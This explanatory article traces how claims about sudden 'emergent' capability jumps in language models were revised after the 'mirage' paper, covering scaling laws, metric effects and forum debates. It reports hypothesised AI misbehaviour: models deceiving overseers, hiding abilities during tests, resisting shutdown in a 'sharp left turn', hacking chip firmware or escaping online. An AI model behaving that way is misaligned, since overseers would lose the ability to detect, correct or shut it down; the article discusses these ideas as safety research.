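# How AI safety researchers revised their claims about sudden capability jumps after the "mirage" paper

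## Background: training loss, task scores and the idea of emergent abilities

Emergent abilities are abilities that a large language model has but smaller models of the same design lack. The term took hold in 2022, when researchers collected dozens of tasks on which models did about as well as guessing until, at a size nobody had forecast, scores rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, and that the same outputs improve smoothly and predictably under other scoring rules. This mattered to AI safety researchers because they had cited such jumps as a reason to think that dangerous capabilities might arrive without warning.

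The argument continues, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the jumps and the objection to them one after the other. To follow it, readers need a few concepts, mostly about the difference between how well a model predicts text and how well it does on a test.

### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rare one or a run of digits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token.

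Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, billions of them in a large model) to make "Paris" more likely. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average penalty for giving the correct token too little probability. For a single token, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave "Paris" 50% and 0.11 if it gave 90%.

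Loss is surprisingly easy to forecast. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. A common form is

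$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is size, data or compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of scaling gets below, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest shrinks. The exponent tends to be small. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local fits to data, not universal theorems, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Within a regime, though, a developer can train a few small models, draw the line and read off roughly what loss a much bigger model will reach.

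### Why a task score can sit near zero while loss falls

Researchers cannot tell from a model's loss whether it can add. To test that, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a metric, which is a rule for scoring the model's answers.

The scoring rule determines whether a near miss scores better than an answer that is far off. Exact string match gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for everything else. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the problem is 100 plus 278, and exact string match would give 376 and −9.34 the same score. Token edit distance counts the tokens that need to be added, deleted or replaced to get the correct answer. If each digit is a token, 376 is one edit away from the correct answer, 378.

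Three-digit addition is the standard example of a jump. Brown and colleagues gave eight sizes of GPT-3 the same 2,000 problems and required exact answers. They used few-shot prompting, which means putting some solved problems in front of the question and doing no further training. The results were:

| Parameters | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.45% |
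| 760 million | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% |

The first six points are slightly above zero, although this is hard to see on an ordinary chart. The smallest model got 3 problems right and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18. Memorisation does not seem to explain the top score. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the test's addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000, and many of the model's wrong answers were slips such as failing to carry a 1.

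Loss could fall steadily through all this partly because the loss in a scaling law averages over every kind of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it. But the loss on the sums can also fall smoothly while the score stays flat, because an exact answer needs every token to be right. Suppose a three-digit answer has one token per digit, the digits are independent, and each step up in model size halves the loss per digit. As that loss falls from 2.4 to 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075, the chance of getting all three digits right rises from 0.07% to 3%, 17%, 41%, 64% and 80%. The smallest model looks incapable and the largest looks competent, even though the model doesn't change suddenly at any step.

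This calculation depends on how the tokenizer splits up numbers. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 contains multi-digit tokens such as "147", as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) notes, so a three-digit answer can be a single token, and there are then no separate token probabilities to multiply. The score can still jump in that case. If the model always outputs its most likely token, it gets zero on a problem until the right answer becomes more likely than every wrong one, no matter how much the right answer's probability has already risen.

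### BIG-bench and the 2022 definition

Two large collections of results made jumps like this a research topic. One was BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), for which 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks. Quanta Magazine reports that performance on most of the tasks rose smoothly with model size. On others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which the BIG-bench researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. They scored tasks for each pattern, calling the scores "linearity" and "breakthroughness". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and a modified arithmetic test among the tasks with high breakthroughness. The BIG-bench researchers also noticed that accuracy could jump on a task while cross-entropy did not, and suspected that the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer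 and colleagues credit them with the observation.

The arithmetic test is the source of the usual claims that GPT-3 "learns to add" at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA, a Google model, at about 68 billion. But the test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and the threshold is only the size at which the score first rises from near zero. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten of OpenAI's own addition problems wrong.

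The other work was a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the survey in four years.

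Most of the evidence came from 210 BIG-bench tasks that two of the survey's co-authors classified by hand. They labelled 67 tasks emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 only with PaLM, a later Google model of up to 540 billion parameters. They labelled 58 smoothly increasing and 45 flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted no category. Wei and colleagues admit that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement, and judgements did differ. They labelled the chemical-elements task smoothly increasing, while the BIG-bench team considered it a breakthrough.

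Their best example of unpredictability is the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. The people who knew GPT-3 best had seen its flat results and misjudged whether more scale would be enough.

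The survey also counts techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

Wei and colleagues were aware of the scoring problem. They wrote that exact string match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To test the idea, they took six BIG-bench tasks that looked emergent in LaMDA and measured the loss on the correct answers alongside the usual scores. On all six, the loss improved as the small models got larger, even while their scores stayed close to random.

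They nevertheless called this explanation incomplete. Many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since multiple-choice accuracy is also all-or-nothing on each question.) Strict scoring of final answers would not explain why the quality of intermediate steps also rose suddenly above random. On three tasks that required the model to write out an answer, they tried every metric that BIG-bench supplied, including some that give partial credit, and saw the jump under all of them. On the written-answer tasks where they plotted loss, the curve bent visibly at about the size where the score rose sharply. They acknowledged that none of this told them how to predict when a jump would come.

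They also didn't think the thresholds were fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM at 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, possibly because of better training data. Later results have made this clearer. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 100% on simple addition. That model is smaller than the GPT-3 model that scored 8.4% on three-digit sums.

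### Three meanings of "emergence"

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they use "emergent" to mean at least three different things. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) sets out several competing definitions.

Sometimes "emergent" means that nobody explicitly designed or trained for the ability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, because programmers specify how the network learns and not how it should solve a problem.

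Sometimes "emergent" means that an ability is present only in larger models. The definition in Wei and colleagues literally requires this, which is compatible with slow progress. CSET notes that professional basketball players have skills they lacked at age five, which they gained through many small improvements. Rogers and Luccioni add that the label becomes questionable once a smaller model shows the same behaviour, as has happened with addition.

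Sometimes emergence also means that the ability appears suddenly, at a scale nobody predicted. The one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, but CSET observes that the survey plainly depends on both, because it does not count abilities that grow gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues treat these two properties as the defining features of emergence, and dispute both. They do not deny that large models can do things small ones can't.

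GPT-3's ability to solve word puzzles was emergent in some of these senses but not in others. In one puzzle, the model had to recover a word from a rotated version of it ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"). Brown and colleagues thought such puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training data, so the ability was undesigned. It also depended heavily on scale, but it improved without a sudden jump. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7 and 37.9%.

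Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) propose a stricter usage in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network performs well and has also formed new, simpler internal representations. A benchmark curve alone cannot establish that, whatever its shape.

Even the suddenness of the increases is hard to establish from the 2022 data. Rogers and Luccioni object that there are too few data points to call the increases sharp, and the model sizes in the survey lend them some support. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher family has none between 7.1 and 280 billion. Even a gradual rise within such a gap would look like a step. The LaMDA results are better evidence of a sudden increase, because that family had thirteen sizes and its arithmetic score began to rise sharply between two that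 differ by a factor of about 2.4. But the larger of the two was also trained on more than twice as much text, so the increase in compute was about fivefold.

Suddenness and unpredictability are also separate properties. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A steep curve would be much less worrying if researchers could predict where the score would take off, while a gradual improvement can still surprise people if nobody is measuring it. CSET's example of the dangerous case is both sudden and unpredictable. In it, a model reaches a scale at which it unexpectedly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities.

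## What safety researchers claimed about sudden jumps before April 2023

Safety researchers drew several conclusions from jumps like the one in GPT-3's addition scores. Some of these were about benchmarks and some were about the whole future of AI, and people often slid from one to another. At least six separate claims were in circulation before the mirage paper:

1. Scores on some tasks jump as models get larger.
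2. Nobody can predict these jumps by looking at smaller models.
3. Dangerous capabilities could therefore arrive without warning.
4. Models sometimes reorganise abruptly on the inside.
5. At some point an AI's capabilities will generalise much further than its alignment (roughly, its tendency to pursue what its developers intended).
6. AI progress as a whole will be discontinuous, with steps much larger than the earlier trend would suggest.

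Researchers could accept some of these claims and reject others. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, for example, agreed that some scores jump but expected AI progress as a whole to be fairly continuous.

### Jumps in scores, and whether anyone could see them coming

Anthropic published the clearest early statement of the first two claims in February 2022, a few months before Wei and colleagues' survey. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable specific capabilities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues thought this was awkward for safety, because the predictable loss lets companies invest in a bigger model with some confidence that it will be better overall, but they can't tell in advance what it will be able to do.

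They attributed this to how little any one task contributes to the overall loss, and compared it to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. The analogy explains why jumps are compatible with scaling laws, but not why a particular task should jump instead of improving steadily. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why this happens.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gave three examples of sudden jumps. The first was GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second was the performance of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing gets 25%. Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. This is weak evidence of a sudden change because there is a large gap between the model sizes. The third was a family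 of Google models that write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase. That is better evidence of a sharp rise, although the largest model still failed most of the time.

Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of surprise that doesn't require a jump. People can type anything into a language model, so it may have abilities that nobody has thought to test. To illustrate this, they asked models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They chose this task partly because, they said, nobody should use language models for it. As the models grew, their accuracy and racial bias both approached those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm.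 The larger the model, the more likely it was to predict wrongly that Black defendants would reoffend, compared with white ones.

Several months earlier, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had listed "emergent hazardous capabilities" among the field's research problems. Under that heading, they grouped three different kinds of evidence. The first was GPT-3's arithmetic, which is about model size. The second was networks that suddenly begin to generalise late in training, which is about training time. The third was an image-and-text model whose users discovered, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. Those users had got better at elicitation, meaning the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do, while the model itself stayed the same.

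Hendrycks and colleagues called for tools to foresee the jumps, which they did not treat as unpredictable in principle. They suggested extrapolating the capabilities of future models and trying to predict what a model can do from its weights alone. They also wanted large research groups to start scanning models for hazardous abilities that nobody had yet observed. To test the scans, researchers could plant hidden abilities in a model and see whether the scans detect them.

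### From surprising scores to missing warnings

None of these jumps involved a dangerous capability. Ganguli and colleagues called their examples "relatively anodyne" and reasoned by analogy that if addition can appear at a scale nobody predicted, a harmful ability might too. This would imply a lack of warning only if the harmful ability appeared suddenly, as addition did, rather than improving gradually like many other tasks. Developers would also have to miss any earlier sign of it, such as partial success on easier versions of the task, and the people responsible for responding would have to need more time than they had.

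In October 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, replied to a Stanford report on large general-purpose models in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He used "emergence" to mean qualitative changes in behaviour that come from varying a quantity, as when ice melts as the temperature rises. He wrote that such changes are often, but not always, sudden. As an example, he cited GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, which appeared over a roughly 30-fold increase in model size. He expected some future abilities to appear just as suddenly, and was particularly concerned that some, such as hacking, could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected deception to emerge as models got better at planning and learned more about their own situation.

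But his argument about response time rested on figures unrelated to the shape of a benchmark curve. He estimated that new AI capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. Governments took over a year to reach a full policy response to COVID-19, and he thought machine learning moved too fast for a delay like that. He also saw a problem in how many applications rely on a few shared models and datasets, which are hard to replace once someone finds a fault. By his estimates, a capability could spread gradually over several years and still become ubiquitous before institutions had responded.

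Hendrycks and colleagues raised a different worry about warnings, that some capabilities might be hard to measure. They pointed out that digital organisms had evolved to detect when researchers were testing them and to "play dead" until the test was over. Volkswagen likewise built cars that cheated emissions tests. An advanced AI trained to win human approval might also learn to hide what it was doing from its overseers. Even a capability that grew steadily could then look like a jump to anyone relying on tests.

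By March 2023 these claims had reached a much wider audience. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The letter gave no reference for that phrase and did not specify whether "emergent capabilities" meant jumps in scores, abilities that nobody had designed, or something else. It also argued for a pause on other grounds, including propaganda, lost jobs and the lack of independent oversight.

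Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had used a similar claim to justify training large models, although the claim also supported a pause in building bigger ones. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) listed reasons for doing safety research on the most advanced systems. The most basic was that large models differ qualitatively from small ones, "including sudden, unpredictable changes". If so, a safety method that works on a small model might fail on a large one, and researchers need large models to find out.

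Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which alignment is essentially unsolvable, might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A reader asked how seriously the company took the risk that a dangerous capability, particularly deception, could jump suddenly in a way researchers could not foresee from experiments on slightly weaker models. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the internals of neural networks, replied that abrupt changes in safety properties were "very possible". But he tended to expect some continuity, because even the jumps that researchers call abrupt usually take place over roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. He added that Anthropic didn't claim to know this with any confidence.

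How reassuring this is depends on how developers scale their models. Anthropic estimated that the compute used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold per year, so a change spread over one order of magnitude would take about a year. But a single developer can cross that range between one model and the next. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so even a gradual change could look sudden between them.

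Olah also suggested that researchers might get some warning of deception. A model might try to deceive its overseers before it could do so well, or the probabilities it assigns to different outputs might hint at deception before it produced a deceptive one. He proposed treating a "treacherous turn" (where an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its operators once it is strong) as something like a phase change in physics. Researchers could deliberately give weak models poor supervision, see whether misalignment develops, and map how it depends on both capability and supervision. That would let them study the transition in models too weak to do much harm.

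### Abrupt changes inside models

The main evidence in 2021 and 2022 that models reorganise abruptly came from watching individual models during training.

One example was grokking, which Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021. They trained small networks on artificial logic and arithmetic problems. After about 1,000 training steps, the networks got all their training examples right and almost none of the unseen ones, which suggests they had memorised the answers. After around 100,000 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems suddenly began to climb, and it was close to perfect by a million. The training loss had been low for most of that time and gave little sign that accuracy was about to improve.

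The other main example was induction heads, which Olah mentioned in his reply. These are components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If a name has already appeared in a document, an induction head helps the model complete it the next time. Anthropic researchers found that induction heads form within a short window of training and leave only a small bump in the loss curve.

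Both findings concern changes during one model's training, while the GPT-3 results compare finished models of different sizes. The findings show that a network's internal workings can change quickly, but not that such a change caused any particular jump between a small model and a larger one.

### The sharp left turn

In June 2022 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on AI alignment since long before large language models, described a much larger kind of jump in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, more or less to the point of threatening the whole world by itself. He called this the "sharp left turn" and argued that, by default, the AI's alignment would not generalise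 along with its capabilities.

The argument is that many different training tasks teach a system the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because these lessons have a common logical structure. Soares compared this to a well that sufficiently capable systems slide into. On this view, nothing similar pulls a system towards the particular goals its developers want, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Worse, a capable system has reasons to resist being shut down whatever its goals are, and these work against any obedience its developers trained into it.

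He illustrated this with an imaginary company that trains its AI in video games and simulated environments. The AI follows instructions in English, lets the operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI then makes the turn, its general skills carry over to the real world but its willingness to be shut down doesn't, and it starts to deceive the operators when that is useful.

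His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, but produced a species that enjoys food and sex for their own sake and invented contraception. Human abilities also broke sharply from the trend among animals in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He used this to argue against people who expected that some larger actor, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could stop any single system from taking control of the future.

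Soares cited no benchmark curves. He said that some apparently good news would not change his mind, such as language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions, because he expected AIs to do better on alignment tests right up until the sharp left turn. He conceded that this was inconvenient, since people who doubted the idea would probably go on doubting it until it was too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn perhaps could too, although he couldn't specify the thresholds.

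The prediction therefore rests heavily on a single historical case. Someone replying to his post pointed out that AI development will resemble evolution in some ways but not others, and that any solution to alignment would exploit at least one of the differences. So the analogy can't rule out a proposal until someone works out which differences matter.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (11 April 2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that human capabilities took off for reasons specific to evolution. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of this is lost when it dies, and natural selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. A species that starts passing on what it learns escapes this bottleneck and can improve very quickly. Pope argued that AI training has no such bottleneck, because the network keeps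 what it has learned from one step to the next. Safety researchers were therefore already arguing about the sharp left turn a few weeks before the mirage paper appeared, on grounds unrelated to metrics.

### Whether AI progress as a whole would be discontinuous

Researchers had been arguing for years about whether AI would advance steadily or in leaps. In November 2021, Paul Christiano debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expected leaps. They spent much of the debate on how to interpret GPT-3.

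One participant had charted the best perplexity scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. GPT-3 was one or two years of normal progress ahead of the trend. That counted as a discontinuity, but he didn't find it very shocking.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought this precisely answered the wrong question. He argued that people cared about GPT-3 because it could learn a task from a few examples, not because of its perplexity on Penn Treebank. The chart could not be used to predict at what size that ability would appear, or how low perplexity would have to fall before a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. He suspected that the overall curve was smooth because it combined hundreds or thousands of separate skills, whose individual plateaus and breakthroughs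 averaged out.

Yudkowsky agreed. He thought there might well be smooth trends underneath even as the world ended, and that someone could point to them in hindsight. He argued that if we had watched the same thing happen on several other planets, we would know which points on the curves corresponded to which events. Because we haven't, we can learn little from the curves about the events that matter.

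Christiano replied that he was happy to predict more than perplexity, and offered forecasts of how much people would pay for AI, which jobs it would do and how well it would score on existing benchmarks. He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones, but Christiano was sceptical of a view that could not be tied to any measurement.

Another objection was close to the later argument about metrics. The participant who had made the chart found it a bit suspicious that the quantity that changed continuously was easy to measure while the one that supposedly jumped was not. He also gave one example in which a measure people care about improved smoothly. Human ratings of whether a Google chatbot's replies were sensible and specific rose almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell.

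Steinhardt took a middle position in an essay from early 2022, reserving the term "phase transition" for emergent changes that are sharp. Most of his historical examples were gradual. Cheap storage made machine learning practical around 1995, and cheap computation did the same for deep neural networks around 2015, but each change took years. His more recent examples were few-shot learning in 2020 and grokking in 2021. Few-shot translation had improved steeply with model size. GPT-3 models' scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 5 to 25 points between roughly 100 million and 400 million parameters.

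He inferred from the shrinking gaps between those dates that trends in AI would break more and more often, which would make it harder to forecast by extending them. He admitted that the list probably suffered from selection bias and a preference for recent events, but he offered to bet on further phase transitions. Four hand-picked examples are weak evidence for a trend. A new approach taking over a field in a few years is also very different from a model gaining an ability between one size and the next.

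### The 2022 dispute over smooth log-likelihoods

Safety researchers were arguing about the mirage paper's central observation almost eight months before it came out. They did so on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, under Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda's post "We may be able to see sharp left turns coming". LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* index page dates the post to 3 September 2022. Nanda also co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise*.

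Perez and Nanda built on the BIG-bench researchers' observation that accuracy could jump when cross-entropy loss did not. On seven tasks where performance began to rise sharply at a certain model size, the log-likelihood of the correct answers (the negative of the loss, so higher is better) rose smoothly.

They inferred that researchers might be able to detect dangerous behaviours before models were capable of them. Researchers could write examples of a model seeking power or showing awareness of its own situation, then measure the probability that models of increasing size assign to them. If the probability rises steadily with size, larger models may eventually produce the behaviour, and researchers could test countermeasures in advance. After some criticism, a clarification was added to the post saying that the method could indicate whether a behaviour would appear, but not exactly when.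 The method's main uses would be to convince other researchers that scaling was risky and to show which alignment failures deserved attention.

Gwern asked what the smooth curves predicted. Nobody had named the log-likelihood at which accuracy would rise sharply, and without such a critical point the plots seemed to him to show the opposite of what the post claimed. He also objected that the post showed smooth curves only for tasks on which accuracy jumped. Tasks on which accuracy stayed flat might have similar curves. If nobody could match the shuffled curves to their tasks, the curves would carry almost no information about which abilities were coming. They would show only that a model improving at many things may or may not improve at a particular one.

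Christiano defended the post. He thought the smooth curves were good evidence that the models were changing gradually underneath, and that the abruptness came from their behaviour or from how researchers evaluated it. As with GPT-3's sums, accuracy might stay low until the model's tendency towards the right answer outweighed the noise in its outputs, or until the model was reliable enough to get every step right. Where the jump appeared would therefore depend on how evaluators defined success, how long the answers were and how much the model's outputs varied. He thought Anthropic's earlier paper, which emphasised unpredictability, would give people a less accurate picture than the post.

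Gwern objected that a smooth loss curve does not imply a smooth change inside the model. Induction heads had already shown that a network can reorganise itself while its loss hardly changes. Christiano answered that the bump in the loss curve is small because induction is only one of many things that affect loss on general text. On text where induction matters, he said, accuracy and loss improve together. In the BIG-bench plots, accuracy and loss were measured on the same questions and only accuracy jumped, so he doubted that a hidden reorganisation caused those jumps. He granted that smooth signs of progress might not always exist, and that researchers might not know where to look for them.

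This is a good answer for the seven tasks, but a practical difficulty remains. Gwern pointed out that a benchmark task is itself a mixture of smaller skills, and that a few rare but vital questions could behave differently from the rest. After a surprise, someone could always explain that progress would have looked smooth on the right subset of questions, but that wouldn't help anyone who had to pick the subset beforehand.

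He also gave an example of a misleading flat curve. "Web of Lies" is a BIG-bench task that asks a model to work out who is telling the truth. With ordinary prompts, Google's PaLM models scored about 50% at every size, which is chance. When researchers prompted the same models to reason step by step, accuracy rose from about 45% in the smallest to nearly 100% in the largest. Anyone who measured only the ordinary scores would have concluded that scale made no difference. Log-likelihoods might be misleading in the same way if the examples were badly chosen.

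Other commenters questioned whether the method could work for dangerous behaviour. Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to the known correct answer to a BIG-bench question, but it's not obvious what the equivalent is for a model hiding its abilities or hacking the firmware of the chips it runs on. Someone else pointed out that the estimated log-likelihood of a chimpanzee inventing algebra would be close to minus infinity, although its close relatives, humans, did invent it. Some readers thought the title wrongly equated a jump on a benchmark with Soares's sharp left turn, in which abilities spread across many domains while alignment fails.

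There was a more technical problem too. Larger models write more coherent text of every kind, so the probability of coherent deceptive text can rise even if they become less inclined to deceive. The quantity of interest is closer to

$$\log P(\text{deceptive and coherent}) - \log P(\text{coherent}),$$

which is the log-probability that a text is deceptive given that it is coherent. Suppose a small model produces coherent text 1% of the time and 10% of that is deceptive, while a large model is coherent 90% of the time and deceptive in 2% of those cases. Coherent deception becomes 18 times as common, from 0.1% to 1.8% of all outputs, even though the tendency to deceive has fallen by a factor of five. Wei and colleagues' survey contains a real case of this sort. On one set of questions, the probabilities that models assigned to the right and the wrong answers both rose with scale, and only separated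 at a little over $10^{22}$ training operations.

Nanda still expected phase changes to be important. He had studied grokking and thought it was tied to specific circuits forming inside the network, although it wasn't obvious to him that something as sophisticated as deception would depend on a single circuit. Christiano guessed that deception would develop more smoothly than any of the BIG-bench tasks, because it combines many skills, which tends to smooth out the jumps in each. He thought researchers could still be surprised, most likely because they hadn't known what to measure.

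Christiano also proposed an experiment to settle the disagreement. Someone who had not seen large models' results on a task would try to predict them from the definition of success, smaller models' log-likelihoods and how much these varied from question to question. Christiano expected the person to succeed and offered to make a quantitative bet on it with Gwern, hoping this would encourage someone to run the experiment. He agreed that until then the plots were only evidence that researchers might be able to predict jumps, not that they already could.

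## How the choice of metric produces an apparent jump

Rylan Schaeffer, then a second-year graduate student, began to doubt emergent abilities during a lecture about them. He noticed that many of the examples relied on a few ways of scoring the models, according to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The BIG-bench researchers had already suspected that the metric contributed to the jumps, and Perez and Nanda had plotted log-likelihoods that improved smoothly while accuracy jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues added a formula for how gradual improvement can look sudden, along with testable predictions.

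### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The formula starts from scaling laws. Suppose that within a family of models the average loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

This version of the power law has no floor, so a large enough model would get every token right. That is reasonable for sums, which have one correct answer, but not for ordinary text, which can continue in many ways. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. For their argument to hold, the loss must fall smoothly and predictably, but it need not follow this curve.

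Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of getting a token right:

$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

Now suppose the correct answer is $L$ tokens long and the metric is exact string match. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, the chance of getting them all right is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L$$

Under token edit distance, each token is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the average number of edits needed is

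$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

This ignores missing and extra tokens, which the authors didn't try to model. For a five-token answer, the formulas give:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Average edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

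Raising per-token accuracy by 20 percentage points removes one mistake from the average five-token answer, but exact match rises by less than 3 points when accuracy goes from 30% to 50% and by 42 points when it goes from 70% to 90%. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a model that gets 90% of tokens right produces a perfect answer 12% of the time, while one that gets 99% right does so 82% of the time.

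Exact match is still a smooth function of $p$. Anyone who knew how $p$ was changing in the small models could calculate when the exact-match score would rise sharply. The rise looks unpredictable to someone who has only the near-zero scores to extrapolate from.

### Small tests and missing model sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues blame two other things besides the metric. One is that tests often contain too few questions to measure a small score. A model that gets 30% of tokens right has a true exact-match score of 0.24%, and the chance that it gets nothing right on a 100-question test is

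$$(1 - 0.0024)^{100} \approx 78\%$$

On 100 questions, the model will usually score zero for exact matches, the same as a model with no ability at all. It would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of giving even one perfect answer. Edit distance needs much less data because every token counts. On the same 100 questions, the model would average about 3.5 edits per answer, with a standard error of only 0.1.

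Researchers also test too few large models to show whether a rise is really sharp. Rogers and Luccioni raised the same objection.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiplying token probabilities can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single letter. This matters because Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on classification tasks as a reason to think strict scoring didn't fully explain sudden jumps.

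Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks to the scoring, which is a step function. BIG-bench's "multiple choice grade" is 1 if the model assigns more probability to the correct option than to any other, and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 40% to 49% leaves the grade at 0, but raising it to 51% changes the grade to 1. The Brier score instead uses the squared error between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. For two options it simplifies to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct option. Lower scores are better, so as $p$ rises from 40% to 49%, 51% and 60%, the score improves from 0.36 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later found that the jump remained on two large exams even with the Brier score.

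A step on each question also doesn't guarantee a jump on the whole test. If a thousand questions cross the threshold at a thousand different model sizes, the average will rise gradually. It will rise sharply only if many questions cross at around the same size, perhaps because they all depend on the same skill. The formula leaves out differences in difficulty because it uses one probability for every question. The step function explains how a multiple-choice score can hide early progress, but not why so many questions would cross the threshold at around the same size.

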